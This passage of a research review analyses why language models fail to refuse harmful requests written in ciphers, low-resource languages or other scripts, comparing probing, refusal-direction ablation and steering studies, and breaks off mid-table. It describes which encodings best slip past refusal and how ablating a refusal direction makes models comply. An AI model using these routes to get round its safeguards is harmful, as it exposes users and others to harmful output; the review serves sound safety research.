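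Fang and colleagues also applied the logit lens just before each replaced word. As examples accumulated, the deeper layers began to rank the replacement above the original, but only when the cipher was consistent. They describe the trend as weak. The test also measures prediction of the next ciphered word, and a word that recurs in a prompt may become more likely even if the model has not decoded it. They also tried Patchscopes, which might have revealed the decoded meaning, but without success.

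### A network that only solves ciphers

A clearer sequence appears in ALICE, a 12-layer transformer with 85 million parameters. Shen and Smith (2025) trained it on English quotations in which a random substitution cipher replaced each letter of the alphabet with another. ALICE has to infer the key from the text alone.

Shen and Smith trained a probe at each layer to predict the original text, then compared how often short and long runs of letters occurred in the predictions and in the true text. The frequencies of single letters roughly matched in the early layers, but those of runs of up to eight letters, which reflect whole words, matched only in later layers. When they instead applied the network's own output stage to each layer, the predictions typically started with common letters, then included common words, and became a coherent sentence only in the deepest layers.

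If chat models worked the same way, a ciphered request might have no recognisable words until late in the forward pass. Decoding letters before words is partly unavoidable, because a word can't be right until most of its letters are, but the depth is specific to ALICE, which can use all 12 of its layers for decoding. ALICE also has advantages over a chat model: it receives one letter per token, every position can draw on the whole text in both directions, and it averages its states over all occurrences of a letter before choosing an answer. A chat model that knows ROT-13 from training would not have to infer the key, and might recognise common ciphered words directly.

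### One pass or many

The one-way limit applies to decoding within a forward pass, but not to decoding by writing out steps. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tested GPT-4 on seven-letter strings in ciphers that shift the alphabet by 1 to 25 places. GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts without written steps, but averaged 32% when it wrote out the decoding letter by letter. It was nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers, so it could carry out the procedure.

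Even with written steps, accuracy rose sharply at a shift of 13, the most common one online. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) gives an example without steps. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, if they don't come, so be it" from ROT-13, a shift about 60 times as common in internet text as a shift of 2. With a shift of 2, it produced "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it", filling in plausible words where it could not recover the real ones. A harm detector could likewise receive a plausible but wrong meaning.

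These are old models. In April 2026, Sweigart informally tested several chat models with one harmless message in ROT-13, the most familiar Caesar shift (*Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, 2026). Even the fast versions, which do not reason at length first, could understand it. Safety filters paused the chat before Anthropic's Opus 4.6 could answer.

Base64 is a harder test of what a model can do without written steps, because it regroups the text's underlying bits instead of replacing each character with another. *Base64Bench* tested how well models convert text into Base64 and back without reasoning or tools. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, making 75.9% of its conversions perfectly. It also perfectly decoded 58% of random strings of about 130 characters, which it could hardly have memorised.

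Yet even a perfect score here would not show that the model decodes a whole request in one pass. A model that writes out "Where is the library?" needs to decode only the first word in the first pass and can decode the rest in later passes. To refuse with its first token, it would already need at least the gist of the request. The gist does not require every character, though, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose to 91.6% when *Base64Bench* also accepted answers that were at least 95% similar to the correct one.

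### When decoding fails altogether

Late decoding can only be an explanation for ciphers that the model is able to decode. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) reports that models decode only ciphers that are common in their training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well on the easier ciphers, followed by GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. All three failed on Bacon's cipher, which writes each letter as a pattern of two symbols. Its rule is simple, but it is rare and produces almost eight times as many tokens as the original text.

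The same models struggled with every cipher of medium or high difficulty. A similar ranking in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) lists Vigenère, in which the shift changes from letter to letter, as medium, and the modern encryption methods RSA and AES as hard. *CipherBank*, which covers nine methods, found a significant gap between ordinary chat models and models that reason in writing before answering. Newer models can probably decode more of these ciphers, especially if they can write out their steps.

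Some failures come from the text, not the model. ALICE often made five or more errors on texts shorter than 30 characters, because several English sentences can fit such a short cipher. "Where is the library?" has 21 characters, so no model could reliably decode it from an unknown substitution cipher without more text or the key. *Rashid* (2026) tested a harder case, an unknown substitution cipher applied to text in a language not identified to the model. The models came nowhere near succeeding, even when explicitly told to decipher the text first.

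The models that decode ciphers best are mostly closed, so outside researchers cannot examine their layers. In *Base64Bench*, models with about 8 billion parameters, the size that most layer-by-layer studies use, could handle almost no base64 beyond common words and phrases. With prompting alone, none of the open models that Fang and Marks tested reasoned legibly in ROT-13, though Claude 3.5 Haiku did. The late harm signal that Frank found in Phi-4-mini is therefore harder to interpret, since a model that small may never have decoded the ciphered prompts.

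## Does harm become visible later when the input is transformed?

If a model decodes transformed input late, a probe should start to separate harmful from harmless requests at a deeper layer in Yoruba or a cipher than in plain English. Few researchers have measured this directly, but several have measured where harm or shared meaning is strongest in the same open models, so a natural first step is to compare the layers they report.

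### The measured layers side by side

Aziz and colleagues ablated a harmfulness direction one layer at a time. Yang and colleagues located the semantic bottleneck, where languages share the most meaning. Upadhyaya and Sikdar looked for the features that best predict a harmful response.

| Model | Total layers | Ablation reduces refusal most | Semantic bottleneck | Harmful-response features peak in English | Harmful-response features peak in seven other languages |
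|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 10 | 14 | 19 | 26–31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 15 | 19 | 21 | 21–26 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 20 | Not measured | 40 | 28–39 |

In Llama and Qwen, refusal depends most on the harm signal four layers before the bottleneck. Late decoding requires this order, but the bottleneck is a single figure pooled across all the languages compared. Llama refuses 82% of harmful requests in Chinese and only 39% in Swahili. Late decoding could explain that gap only if Swahili reached shared meaning later than Chinese, and the pooled figure cannot show whether it does.

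The bottleneck is the layer where the difference between clustering by meaning and clustering by language is largest, but other layers may come close. If this difference were 0.30 at layer 14 and 0.28 at layer 10, layer 14 would be the bottleneck even though the languages would share almost as much meaning at layer 10.

A model may not need shared meaning to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. When Yang and colleagues plotted Llama's states in two dimensions, English and Swahili requests formed separate clusters in the shallow layers, but each cluster already had a visible boundary between harmful and harmless requests. A detector learned from English could still miss the Swahili boundary if it lies in a different direction. But Aziz and colleagues found that a direction computed from widely used languages separated harmful from harmless requests far better than chance in all six low-resource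 languages they tested. They measured this at the layers in the ablation column, so some harm signal is readable before the bottleneck in Llama and Qwen. Differences in wording could account for some of the separation in both studies.

The ablation layers and the feature peaks are also hard to compare because the two studies used different questions and token positions, and the features predict how the model will respond, not whether the request is harmful.

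The last column at least applies one method to several languages. In Llama, the features peak later in all seven languages than in English, as expected if decoding happens late. But their order makes little sense as a ranking of difficulty, since German peaks later (layer 28) than Hindi (layer 26). In Gemma, the features peak earlier in all seven languages than in English. Chinese has the latest peak of any language in Llama and the earliest in Gemma. None of the seven is a low-resource language, so a delay might still exist in languages the models handle less well.

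### The harm layer depends on the examples

The choice of harmless examples can move the apparent harm layer a long way. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained English probes at every layer of two models and noted where they worked best. In one version, the harmless examples were ordinary instructions from an unrelated dataset. In the other, all the examples came from XSTest, a collection of safe questions with alarming wording and unsafe questions that resemble them. (The paper describes even the XSTest prompts it labels harmful as safe requests. This is probably a slip, because XSTest's contrast prompts are unsafe.)

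With ordinary instructions, the best layer was 13 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and 3 of 32 in Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model. With XSTest, it was 23 in Qwen and 20 in Aya. Balani and Panda think this suggests that recognising harm requires more computation than recognising suspicious wording. If layer 23 is right for Qwen, harm recognition peaks four layers after the bottleneck, and the order in the table reverses.

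These estimates of the best layer are not very precise. Qwen's English probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 on the easier examples and 0.997 on XSTest, so other layers probably scored almost as well, and tiny differences may have decided which layer scored highest.

Balani and Panda then applied the English probes to nine other languages, but reported results only for the layer that worked best in English. On the XSTest examples in Qwen, AUROC was 0.993 in French, 0.931 in Hindi, 0.786 in Swahili and 0.561 in Amharic. Late decoding could explain the Amharic result if the score rose over the remaining five layers. If it stayed low, the signal would be weak, absent or in a form that an English probe cannot detect. Telling these explanations apart would require scores from the later layers.

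Their work does test whether a delay could come from the tokeniser splitting some languages into more fragments than others. For each English word, Qwen's tokeniser uses about 1.1 tokens in Chinese and 8.2 in Telugu, and languages with more tokens tended to lose more accuracy when the examples got harder. Hindi and Amharic need almost the same number of tokens (5.3 and 5.2), but AUROC fell by 0.07 in Hindi and 0.42 in Amharic, so fragmentation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

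Studies using other methods have found safety-related signals in still other layers. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) reports that a signal based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty, separated harmful from safe prompts best between about 50% and 85% of the way through three models and weakened sharply at the last layer. *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (2026) reports that different layers respond to different kinds of harmful content, and that some layers that matter for safety are shared across languages while others are specific to one. A fair test of late decoding therefore has to use the same method, examples and token position in every language.

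### Depth profiles in 18 languages

The most direct test of this kind comes from Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*. They started with 385 harmful English requests and had GPT-5.4 write a harmless counterpart for each by replacing the harmful phrase. They then machine-translated every pair into 17 other languages and grouped the 18 languages into four tiers by how much training data exists for them:

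- Tier 1: English, Spanish, Chinese, German and French
- Tier 2: Arabic, Russian, Korean and Japanese
- Tier 3: Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili
- Tier 4: Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese

Ifebi and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. For each language and layer, they trained a new probe on the state at the last template marker before the response and tested it on held-out requests. A probe trained in each language can find a harm signal even if it takes a different form from the English one. It can also pick up a difference in meaning at layers where the model has no harm detector of its own.

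They also used a silhouette score to measure how clearly harmful and harmless requests formed separate groups, and they measured the angle between each language's harm directions and the English ones. An angle of 0° means the directions coincide, and 90° means they have nothing in common.

| Measurement | What late decoding predicts for a difficult language | What Ifebi and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
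| Probe AUROC | Near 0.5 in early layers, then a rise | At least 0.85 from early layers onward in tiers 1–3; close to 0.5 in late layers for Yoruba and Zulu |
| Silhouette score | A later rise than in English | Lower-resource languages fell behind by the middle layers and did not recover; Guaraní was near or below zero at every layer |
| Angle to the English harm directions | A fall once the meaning emerges | Little change with depth: 40–65° in tier 1 and about 85–90° in tier 4 |

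None of these results matches what late decoding predicts. In tiers 2 and 3, harm is readable from early layers, with no obvious delay. In tier 4, it does not become clearer in the later layers, and in Yoruba and Zulu the probes do worst there. Swahili is an exception within its tier, because its harmful and harmless requests were much less distinct than those in Turkish, Indonesian or Hindi.

The low late-layer scores in Yoruba and Zulu could be a result of the missing refusals instead of their cause. Zhao and colleagues found that states at the last prompt token group by whether the model is about to refuse. In English, a model refuses most of the harmful requests and answers the harmless ones, so a late probe can separate them by detecting the coming refusal. Llama and Qwen usually answered the harmful Yoruba requests too, so the probe had few refusals to detect. Probes at the last word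 of the request would be less affected by this problem.

The angles also call for caution, because each probe has thousands of weights fitted to only a few hundred pairs of requests. Many different sets of weights can fit so little data about equally well, so two probes for the same concept may point in quite different directions. Even French and the other tier 1 languages were at least 40° from English, so the contrast between tiers is more informative than the size of any single angle.

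### Failure types

Ifebi and colleagues also sorted each combination of language and layer into one of three failure types. They call a failure upstream if the harm signal is too weak to start a refusal, downstream if the harm signal is strong but something suppresses the refusal signal, and mixed if both signals are weak. Most combinations were mixed. A few in tier 4 were upstream, and none were downstream.

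If the model decodes the input late, the later layers should show something close to a downstream failure, where the harm is clear but no refusal follows. The absence of such failures is only modest evidence against late decoding, because the labels depend on thresholds. The paper is also inconsistent about mixed failures, since elsewhere it describes one as a usable harm signal that is below the level needed for refusal.

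The paper attributes the refusal failures mainly to a weak harm signal. Along the refusal direction that best separated harmful from harmless requests across languages, the gap between the two was 9.7 in English and 5.3 on average in other languages for Qwen, and 2.8 and 0.75 for Llama. In tier 4, the gap was close to zero in all three models. The paper concludes that refusal fails in most difficult languages because too little of the harm signal reaches an otherwise intact refusal mechanism, and that in the lowest-resource languages the harm signal itself collapses first.

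Guaraní fits that account, with poor separation at every layer. Yoruba and Zulu fit less well if their probes failed only in late layers, because refusals normally start in earlier layers. If refusals were missing for lack of a harm signal, languages with a stronger harm signal at the end of the request should also have a stronger refusal signal afterwards. Across languages, this correlation was positive in Qwen (0.53) but negative in Llama (−0.68) and Aya (−0.79). This evidence is all correlational, and Ifebi and colleagues leave activation patching to future work.

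### Could the probes rely on single words?

Human reviewers checked that each harmless request kept the structure and length of the harmful original, so a probe can't tell them apart by length or sentence type, as it could with earlier datasets. Ifebi and colleagues say this stops a probe from using surface features, but the words that make the request harmful still differ. In one pair, a phrase about inciting violence becomes one about encouraging peace.

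A probe trained on Hindi requests could therefore learn that the Hindi words for violence or theft usually appear in requests labelled harmful. Attention could carry traces of those words to the last token within a few layers, before the model represents the meaning of the whole request. These traces explain an AUROC of 0.85 in early layers more easily than a full understanding of the request does. The pairs would be a better test if the test requests used harmful words that never appeared in training.

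Word cues would make harm seem to appear early, so they could hide a real delay in tiers 2 and 3. But they cannot explain why the signal does not rise in the later layers in tier 4. If the models decoded Yoruba in those layers, the probes there could use the meaning as well as any word cues, and their accuracy should improve. Poor machine translation could explain the missing rise, because a model cannot decode meaning that the translation has lost.

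### Does the harm signal collapse in romanised text?

Ifebi and colleagues propose a more drastic failure for transliteration, in which writing a language such as Chinese or Hindi in Latin letters makes the harm signal collapse before it reaches the refusal mechanism. If they are right, the model never recovers enough of the meaning to recognise the harm, so the order of its layers doesn't matter.

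The paper's depth profiles all come from ordinary translation, though, so they do not show whether, or at which layer, the signal collapses in romanised text. The evidence for a collapse is mostly that the models' responses varied with script. Romanisation may also remove some of the meaning before the model receives the text. For example, many different Chinese words share a spelling when written in Latin letters without tone marks.

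Bin Safi found that five of six models scored above 97% when asked to convert ITRANS requests back into their original script, which is hard to reconcile with a general loss of meaning. However, the models were told to convert the text, and they may not decode it as fully when they simply respond to it.

### Signs of a late rise in Swahili

Some evidence points to a delay. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Native speakers corrected the translated requests and wrote second versions adapted to local culture. The researchers trained a probe on English at each layer and applied it to the other languages without further training. In Llama, the probe's confidence that Swahili requests were unsafe rose in later layers. For Hausa and Twi, its confidence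 was often low, with isolated increases in late layers.

This can be true even if harm is readable early in Swahili. A probe trained on Swahili can use the harm signal in whatever form it takes, but a probe trained on English works only to the extent that the signal resembles the English one. The signal might be present from the start and come to resemble the English one only later. That would affect a detector that developed on English much as late decoding would.

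The resemblance was still limited in the middle of the model. Oppong and colleagues calculated how much of the English shift from harmless to harmful requests also appeared in the other languages. At layer 16, about 27% of it appeared for Swahili in Llama. The figure was below 10% for nearly every other combination of language and model, and several shifted slightly in the opposite direction.

Rising confidence is evidence of recognition only if harmless Swahili requests do not produce the same rise. Oppong and colleagues examined only layers 14 to 24, which leaves out layer 10, where refusal depends most on the harm signal in Llama-3.1-8B. The rise in Swahili occurred in one model, so it may reflect that model's training more than low-resource languages in general.

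### Ciphers before and after a model learns them

Researchers can use ciphers to compare the same model before and after it learns to decode the input. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), He, Sel and colleagues trained several kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B to detect conversations about biological harm in plain text. The probes reached an AUROC of only 57% to 67% on text in five ciphers that are rare in ordinary training data.

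Next, they fine-tuned the model on general chat conversations in each cipher and on examples that explained the encoding, then retested the same probes. AUROC rose to between 96% and 99%. The paper's headline figure is 98.85%, compared with 99.90% on plain text.

Before the fine-tuning, the probes detected little harm, as expected if the model could not decode the text. Afterwards, they detected it even though He and colleagues had not retrained them, so the harm signal must have been much like the one in plain text. Fine-tuning on general conversations was enough to produce this change, so the model apparently did not need to learn separately what harm looks like in each cipher.

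The result cannot show at which layer the harm appeared. At each token $t$, the probe joins the activations $\phi_t$ from all the layers into one long vector and computes a single score:

$$z_t = W^\top [\phi_t^{(1)}; \phi_t^{(2)}; \dots; \phi_t^{(L)}] + b.$$

The main version of the probe averages these scores over windows of 16 tokens and trains on the eight highest-scoring windows. The final number does not show whether a signal came from layer 8 or layer 28.

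Because the weights in $W$ come from plain text, the detection score weakly constrains when harm becomes visible in ciphered text. If the weights were mostly on middle layers and harm emerged only in the late layers, detection should have worsened much more than it did. But the weights may be mostly on late layers, in which case a delay would barely affect the score.

The experiment also differs from an ordinary ciphered request in ways that matter for timing. The probe can keep accumulating signal while the model responds, so some of that signal may come from tokens after the request. The fine-tuning adjusted every layer and may have taught the model to decode earlier than it would have if it had learned the cipher during general training. He and colleagues also tested whether the probe detected harm, not whether the model refused.

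Researchers could test late decoding directly by training a separate probe for each layer on plain text, applying the probes to ciphered requests in the fine-tuned model, and comparing the depths at which detection becomes reliable for plain and ciphered requests. For now, the main depth-by-depth evidence on harm in ciphers is Frank's ambiguous result in Phi-4-mini.

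## When a harmful request in a low-resource language is answered, was the harm missed?

A model that answers a harmful request in Yoruba may have failed to recognise the harm, or recognised it and answered anyway. Two research groups looked for the cause in the same three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B), using many of the same translated requests. Wang and colleagues think the models don't separate harmful requests from harmless ones clearly enough outside English, but Aziz and colleagues think the models usually do separate them and often fail to act on the difference.

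### One refusal direction for many languages

Wang and colleagues built the PolyRefuse dataset by machine-translating harmful and harmless English requests into 13 languages. They computed refusal directions from several of these languages, using 128 requests of each kind, and ablated each direction while the model processed requests in the other languages.

The directions transferred well across languages. Ablating one derived from German, Chinese or Thai made the models comply with roughly 90% or more of the harmful requests in every language where they would normally refuse most of them. Ablating the English direction had a similar effect. Adding it reduced compliance, and in Gemma compliance fell to zero in most languages.

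This is likely because a refusal direction from one language was nearly parallel to the difference between harmful and harmless requests in another, especially near the layer it came from (about layer 12 in Llama).

When a model refuses, it seems to use much the same direction in every language. That doesn't show whether the harm in a Yoruba request ever affects the model's state along that direction. Before computing the directions, the researchers also dropped any harmful request that the model did not lean towards refusing, which skews the method towards refused requests.

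### Why Yoruba is an exception

Yoruba fits this pattern less well. Adding the English direction in Gemma reduced compliance with Yoruba requests only from 58% to 28%, and directions computed from Yoruba transferred poorly to most other languages.

Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to poor separation between harmful and harmless requests. In their plots, the two kinds of request formed clearly separate clusters in English but less distinct ones in other languages. The harmful requests that a model answered lay between the two clusters. They measured the separation with the silhouette score, and the table gives their results for Llama.

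| Language | Harmful requests answered | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 |

English does stand out, but the scores can't explain the results for Yoruba. Llama's score for separating harmful from harmless requests was higher in Yoruba than in German, yet it answered more than twenty times as many harmful requests in Yoruba. Yoruba also scored higher than German in Qwen, though not in Gemma. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact group, which raises the score even if they lie close to the harmless ones. If so, the score is a poor measure of the separation that their explanation depends on.

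Their better evidence comes from six other languages. They computed the average difference between a model's internal states on harmful requests it answered and on those it refused. Subtracting this difference from the states for answered requests restored refusal in at least 75% of cases, so the two groups differ in a consistent way. But the researchers took the states from the positions where refusal forms, so the difference may reflect whether the model was about to refuse as much as whether it recognised the harm.

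### Evidence that the models do separate harm

Aziz and colleagues extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and grouped them by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. The six low-resource languages, each making up less than 0.1% of the archive, are Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, high-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource | Harmless requests refused, low-resource |
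|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 9.8% |

These rates depend on an automatic judge, GPT-4o-mini. Human annotators agreed with it on 92.5% of 600 responses, but when it was wrong, it mostly counted answers as refusals, so the true refusal rates are probably lower. Aziz and colleagues report that Gemma refused 66.6% of Yoruba requests, while the figures from Wang and colleagues, who used another judge, imply 43.4%. Some refusals also have little to do with harm, since Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful Yoruba requests and 39.8% of harmless ones.

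Aziz and colleagues tested whether the models could separate harmful from harmless requests. They scored each request's harmfulness by how far its state lay along the direction they had computed from ten high-resource languages, at the layer where ablating that direction reduced refusal most. In most languages, the score separated the two kinds of request with an AUROC above 0.85, and even the weakest results were far above chance. Some languages had good separation but a refusal rate below 25%. A complete lack of harm information therefore can't explain many of the failures.

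This is compatible with the low silhouette scores, because the silhouette score uses the distance between whole states, while the harmfulness score measures position along only one direction. Suppose two harmful requests have the states (1, 10) and (1, −10), and two harmless ones have (0, 10) and (0, −10). The first coordinate perfectly separates the harmful requests from the harmless ones, but each harmful state is 1 away from a harmless state and 20 away from the other harmful one.

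### How a fixed threshold loses refusals

A model can separate harmful requests from harmless ones and still fail to refuse the harmful ones if they score too low. The table shows invented scores for a model that refuses any request scoring above 50.

| Request | Scores in English | Scores in a low-resource language |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 25, 35, 45, 55, 65 |
| Harmless | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | −10, 0, 10, 20, 30 |

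The model refuses all five harmful requests in English but only two in the other language. In that language, the harmful request still scores higher than the harmless one in 24 of the 25 possible pairs, an AUROC of 0.96. Lowering the threshold to 32, or adding 18 to every score, would make the model refuse four harmful requests and still no harmless ones.

Aziz and colleagues found this kind of downward shift in all three models. They then added the direction to the models' states in increasing amounts. Refusal of harmful requests rose in the low-resource languages, but it peaked at a larger addition than in the high-resource languages.

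A larger addition is what the shift predicts, but adding the direction could have restored refusal even if the model had missed the harm.

As part of a repair method, Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on the model's states and added the direction only when the classifier labelled a request harmful. In Gemma, the classifier had labelled 94% of the requests that still went unrefused as harmless. In Qwen, it had labelled 68% of such requests as harmful, but the model did not refuse them even with the direction added. Llama's failures were split about evenly between the two kinds.

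The most extreme case was Amharic in Qwen. The classifier labelled 84% of harmful requests as harmful, but Qwen did not refuse 52% of all harmful requests, even after the researchers strengthened the signal along this direction. A weak signal is therefore not enough to explain those failures.

Some of these responses may not have been real answers, though. The judge was instructed to count garbled or irrelevant text as a non-refusal unless it clearly declined the request. Native speakers who assessed Qwen2.5's output for Oppong and colleagues found the Amharic script severely corrupted.

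### Harm, or just an alarming topic?

Balani and Panda challenge the claim that the harm signal survives translation. Aziz and colleagues compared harmful requests with ordinary instructions on unrelated topics, so a direction could separate the two without representing harm very precisely. In the similar dataset that Balani and Panda used, request length alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.69.

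In Qwen, their English probe transferred almost perfectly to low-resource languages on those easy comparisons, scoring 0.977 in Amharic and 0.991 in Swahili. On the similarly worded requests in XSTest, the scores fell to 0.561 and 0.786. Scores fell by an average of 0.017 in high-resource languages, 0.042 in medium-resource ones and 0.276 in low-resource ones. A second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, showed the same pattern.

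Poor translation probably doesn't explain the whole fall in AUROC. Translating the requests back into English worked about equally well for Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese, but AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. However, the two tests also differed in their harmful requests and in the layer used, so the change in harmless requests may not explain the whole fall either.

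Balani and Panda argue that an adjusted threshold can restore refusals even when the harm signal is weak. This undermines the idea that the signal is intact, but it doesn't fully explain why the models failed to refuse. The requests they failed to refuse in PolyRefuse were mostly blatant. A crude signal that separates blatant harm from ordinary instructions should be enough for a model to refuse those, and the models evidently have such a signal in Amharic and Swahili.

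### Languages in which the model hardly ever refuses

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in the original PolyRefuse. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated the method on Qwen2.5-14B. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English.

| Language | Compliance, unmodified model | After ablating the English direction | After ablating the language's own direction | After adding the English direction | Silhouette score |
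|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 99.8% | 95.5% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 97.7% | 72.2% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 99.1% | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |

Belarusian, which is closely related to Russian, behaved much like the languages in the original study. In Bashkir and Tajik, the model had so few refusals left to remove that raw compliance rates say little about transfer. Ivanova therefore calculated how much of the remaining room for compliance each ablation used up:

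$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}.$$

For the English direction in Bashkir, this is (0.977 − 0.879) / (1 − 0.879), or about 0.81. The few refusals in Bashkir therefore depend largely on the English direction.

Directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik did much worse, and had no positive effect even in their own languages. Ivanova concludes that directions are universal only if they come from languages in which the model is already at least partly safety-aligned, and that the Bashkir and Tajik directions cannot reliably control refusal in any language. The second claim is too strong, because ablating the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9% ($\Delta$ = 0.63).

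The failure of the Bashkir direction also can't show whether the model missed the harm. The model refuses only about one harmful request in eight, so the method has few refusals to guide its choice of vector and would probably find a poor direction even if the model represented harm well.

The silhouette scores are more relevant. Harmful and harmless requests were poorly separated in Bashkir and Tajik, which supports Wang and colleagues' explanation. Yoruba scored only 0.085 in this model, although its scores in Llama and Qwen2.5-7B were surprisingly high. But poor translation could partly explain the low scores, especially in Bashkir, where Ivanova checked the translation using Russian and Turkish.

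### A harm signal that goes unused

Sarvam-30B is the clearest case of a model failing to use a harm signal. Kompella and Mahajan compared each harmful request with a closely matched harmless one, in English and five Indian languages. At layer 11 of 19, the English harm direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with those of the Indian languages.

Adding the harm direction at layer 10 during generation made the model refuse 65% of the harmful Indian-language requests it had previously answered, but only 4% of the harmless ones. A random direction of the same size restored refusal in about 13% of the harmful cases. Because the harmful and harmless requests received the same addition, the model must already have been processing them differently. This is much better evidence of an existing harm signal than adding the direction only to harmful requests would provide.

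Several things seem to go wrong after that. Sarvam is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only a few of its many specialised feed-forward parts, called experts. The experts most associated with harm overlapped considerably between English and the Indian languages at layer 11, but hardly at all at layer 18. The attention part of layer 18 also made refusal less likely. Halving its output restored refusal in 54% of cases, with little effect on fluency.

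Swain and Dutta (2026) describe a comparable effect in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*. They report that when someone rewrites a harmful request, for example as fiction, other features suppress a safety feature. They did not test translation.

Even in Sarvam, the harm signal was weaker outside English. The average difference between harmful and harmless requests had a length of 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the Indian languages. When a model answers a harmful request in one of these languages, the weaker signal and a failure to act on it could both contribute.

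### Do the findings conflict?

Wang and colleagues and Aziz and colleagues disagree less than they first appear to. A downward shift in harmfulness scores and poor separation are both weak harm signals, even though Aziz and colleagues describe the shift as a failure to act. A separate failure to act is needed to explain only the findings from Sarvam and the requests that Qwen still did not refuse after the researchers added the direction.

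The results for Swahili and Amharic conflict more seriously. In Qwen2.5, Aziz and colleagues found that harmful and harmless requests were well separated at layer 15, but Oppong and colleagues found that the shift from harmless to harmful requests at layer 16 was almost zero compared with the shift in English. The two teams used different requests and measured along different directions, one computed from ten languages pooled together and the other from English alone. A small shift can also separate two groups well if the scores within each group vary little. The results agree better in Llama, where the shift in Swahili was about 27% of the English one and there was none in Amharic. Llama refused 39% of harmful requests in Swahili but only 10% in Amharic.

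Oppong and colleagues think the models understand the requests but fail to connect them to refusal. They cite another model, Mistral, whose fluent Swahili answer complied with a harmful request. That answer is good evidence of comprehension in Swahili, but the native speakers in their study judged most models weak at understanding Twi and Amharic.

The model's proficiency in the language probably explains much of the difference. Sarvam recognises harm in the Indian languages it was built for, but doesn't always refuse the request. In Swahili, the models' harm signal is often too weak. In Amharic and Bashkir, they may at best distinguish blatantly harmful requests from ordinary ones, so they probably miss much of the less obvious harm. Refusal also varies by model. Gemma refused 73% of harmful requests in Amharic, while Qwen refused 4%. Upadhyaya and Sikdar find that refusal is universal across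 languages only in models whose safety features are largely independent of language.

### What the findings imply about timing

Wang and colleagues measured how well harmful and harmless requests separate at the layer where they extracted the refusal direction. If the separation there is poor, the harm may never become clear, or it may become clear in a later layer. Their explanation is therefore compatible with late decoding.

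The results from Aziz and colleagues count against a strict version of late decoding, because some harm signal is already present at the layer where refusal depends on it most. But the signal could be weak at that layer because decoding is late and the signal is still rising. In the invented example, the low-resource scores might reach the English level six layers later, after the layers that start a refusal. Scores from those later layers would be needed to tell whether the signal rises or stays weak.

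Bashkir shows some sign of a delay. Ivanova extracted the English direction at layer 30 of 48, where the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to it. The two directions were most similar later, at layers 35 to 40. In Tajik, however, the similarity with English peaked before the extraction layer, at layers 20 to 25, and the model complied with even more of the harmful requests than in Bashkir. A late peak therefore can't explain all of these failures.

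Late decoding is least plausible in Sarvam. The harm signal was strongest around layer 9, early enough for an added harm signal to restore refusal. The model also wrote 90% to 95% of its reasoning about Indian-language requests in the Latin alphabet, apparently mostly in English. If that reasoning restated the request, any harm detector could have responded to the English version, even for the requests Sarvam answered.

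## When a request is rewritten in another script, what fails?

A model may fail to refuse a harmful request in Yoruba because it knows little Yoruba, but that explanation is less convincing when only the spelling or script changes. Bin Safi prepared 200 harmful requests in six written forms, with Arabic in Arabic script and Arabizi, Hindi in Devanagari and ITRANS, and English in ordinary spelling and leetspeak. Ten open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, responded to every request in all six forms.

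The models refused 78% to 99% of the requests in the ordinary forms. Rewriting the requests lowered the refusal rate of every model, but by very different amounts. Qwen3-4B's rate fell from 94% in Arabic script to 5% in Arabizi, while Gemma-3-27B's fell from 97% to 74%.

### What the models write instead of refusing

A judge model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, sorted the 12,000 responses into four groups. The table gives the average percentages for the ten models.

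| Form of the request | Refusal | Off topic | On topic | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 93.2 | 1.2 | 5.6 | 0.1 |
| Arabizi | 25.4 | 64.2 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
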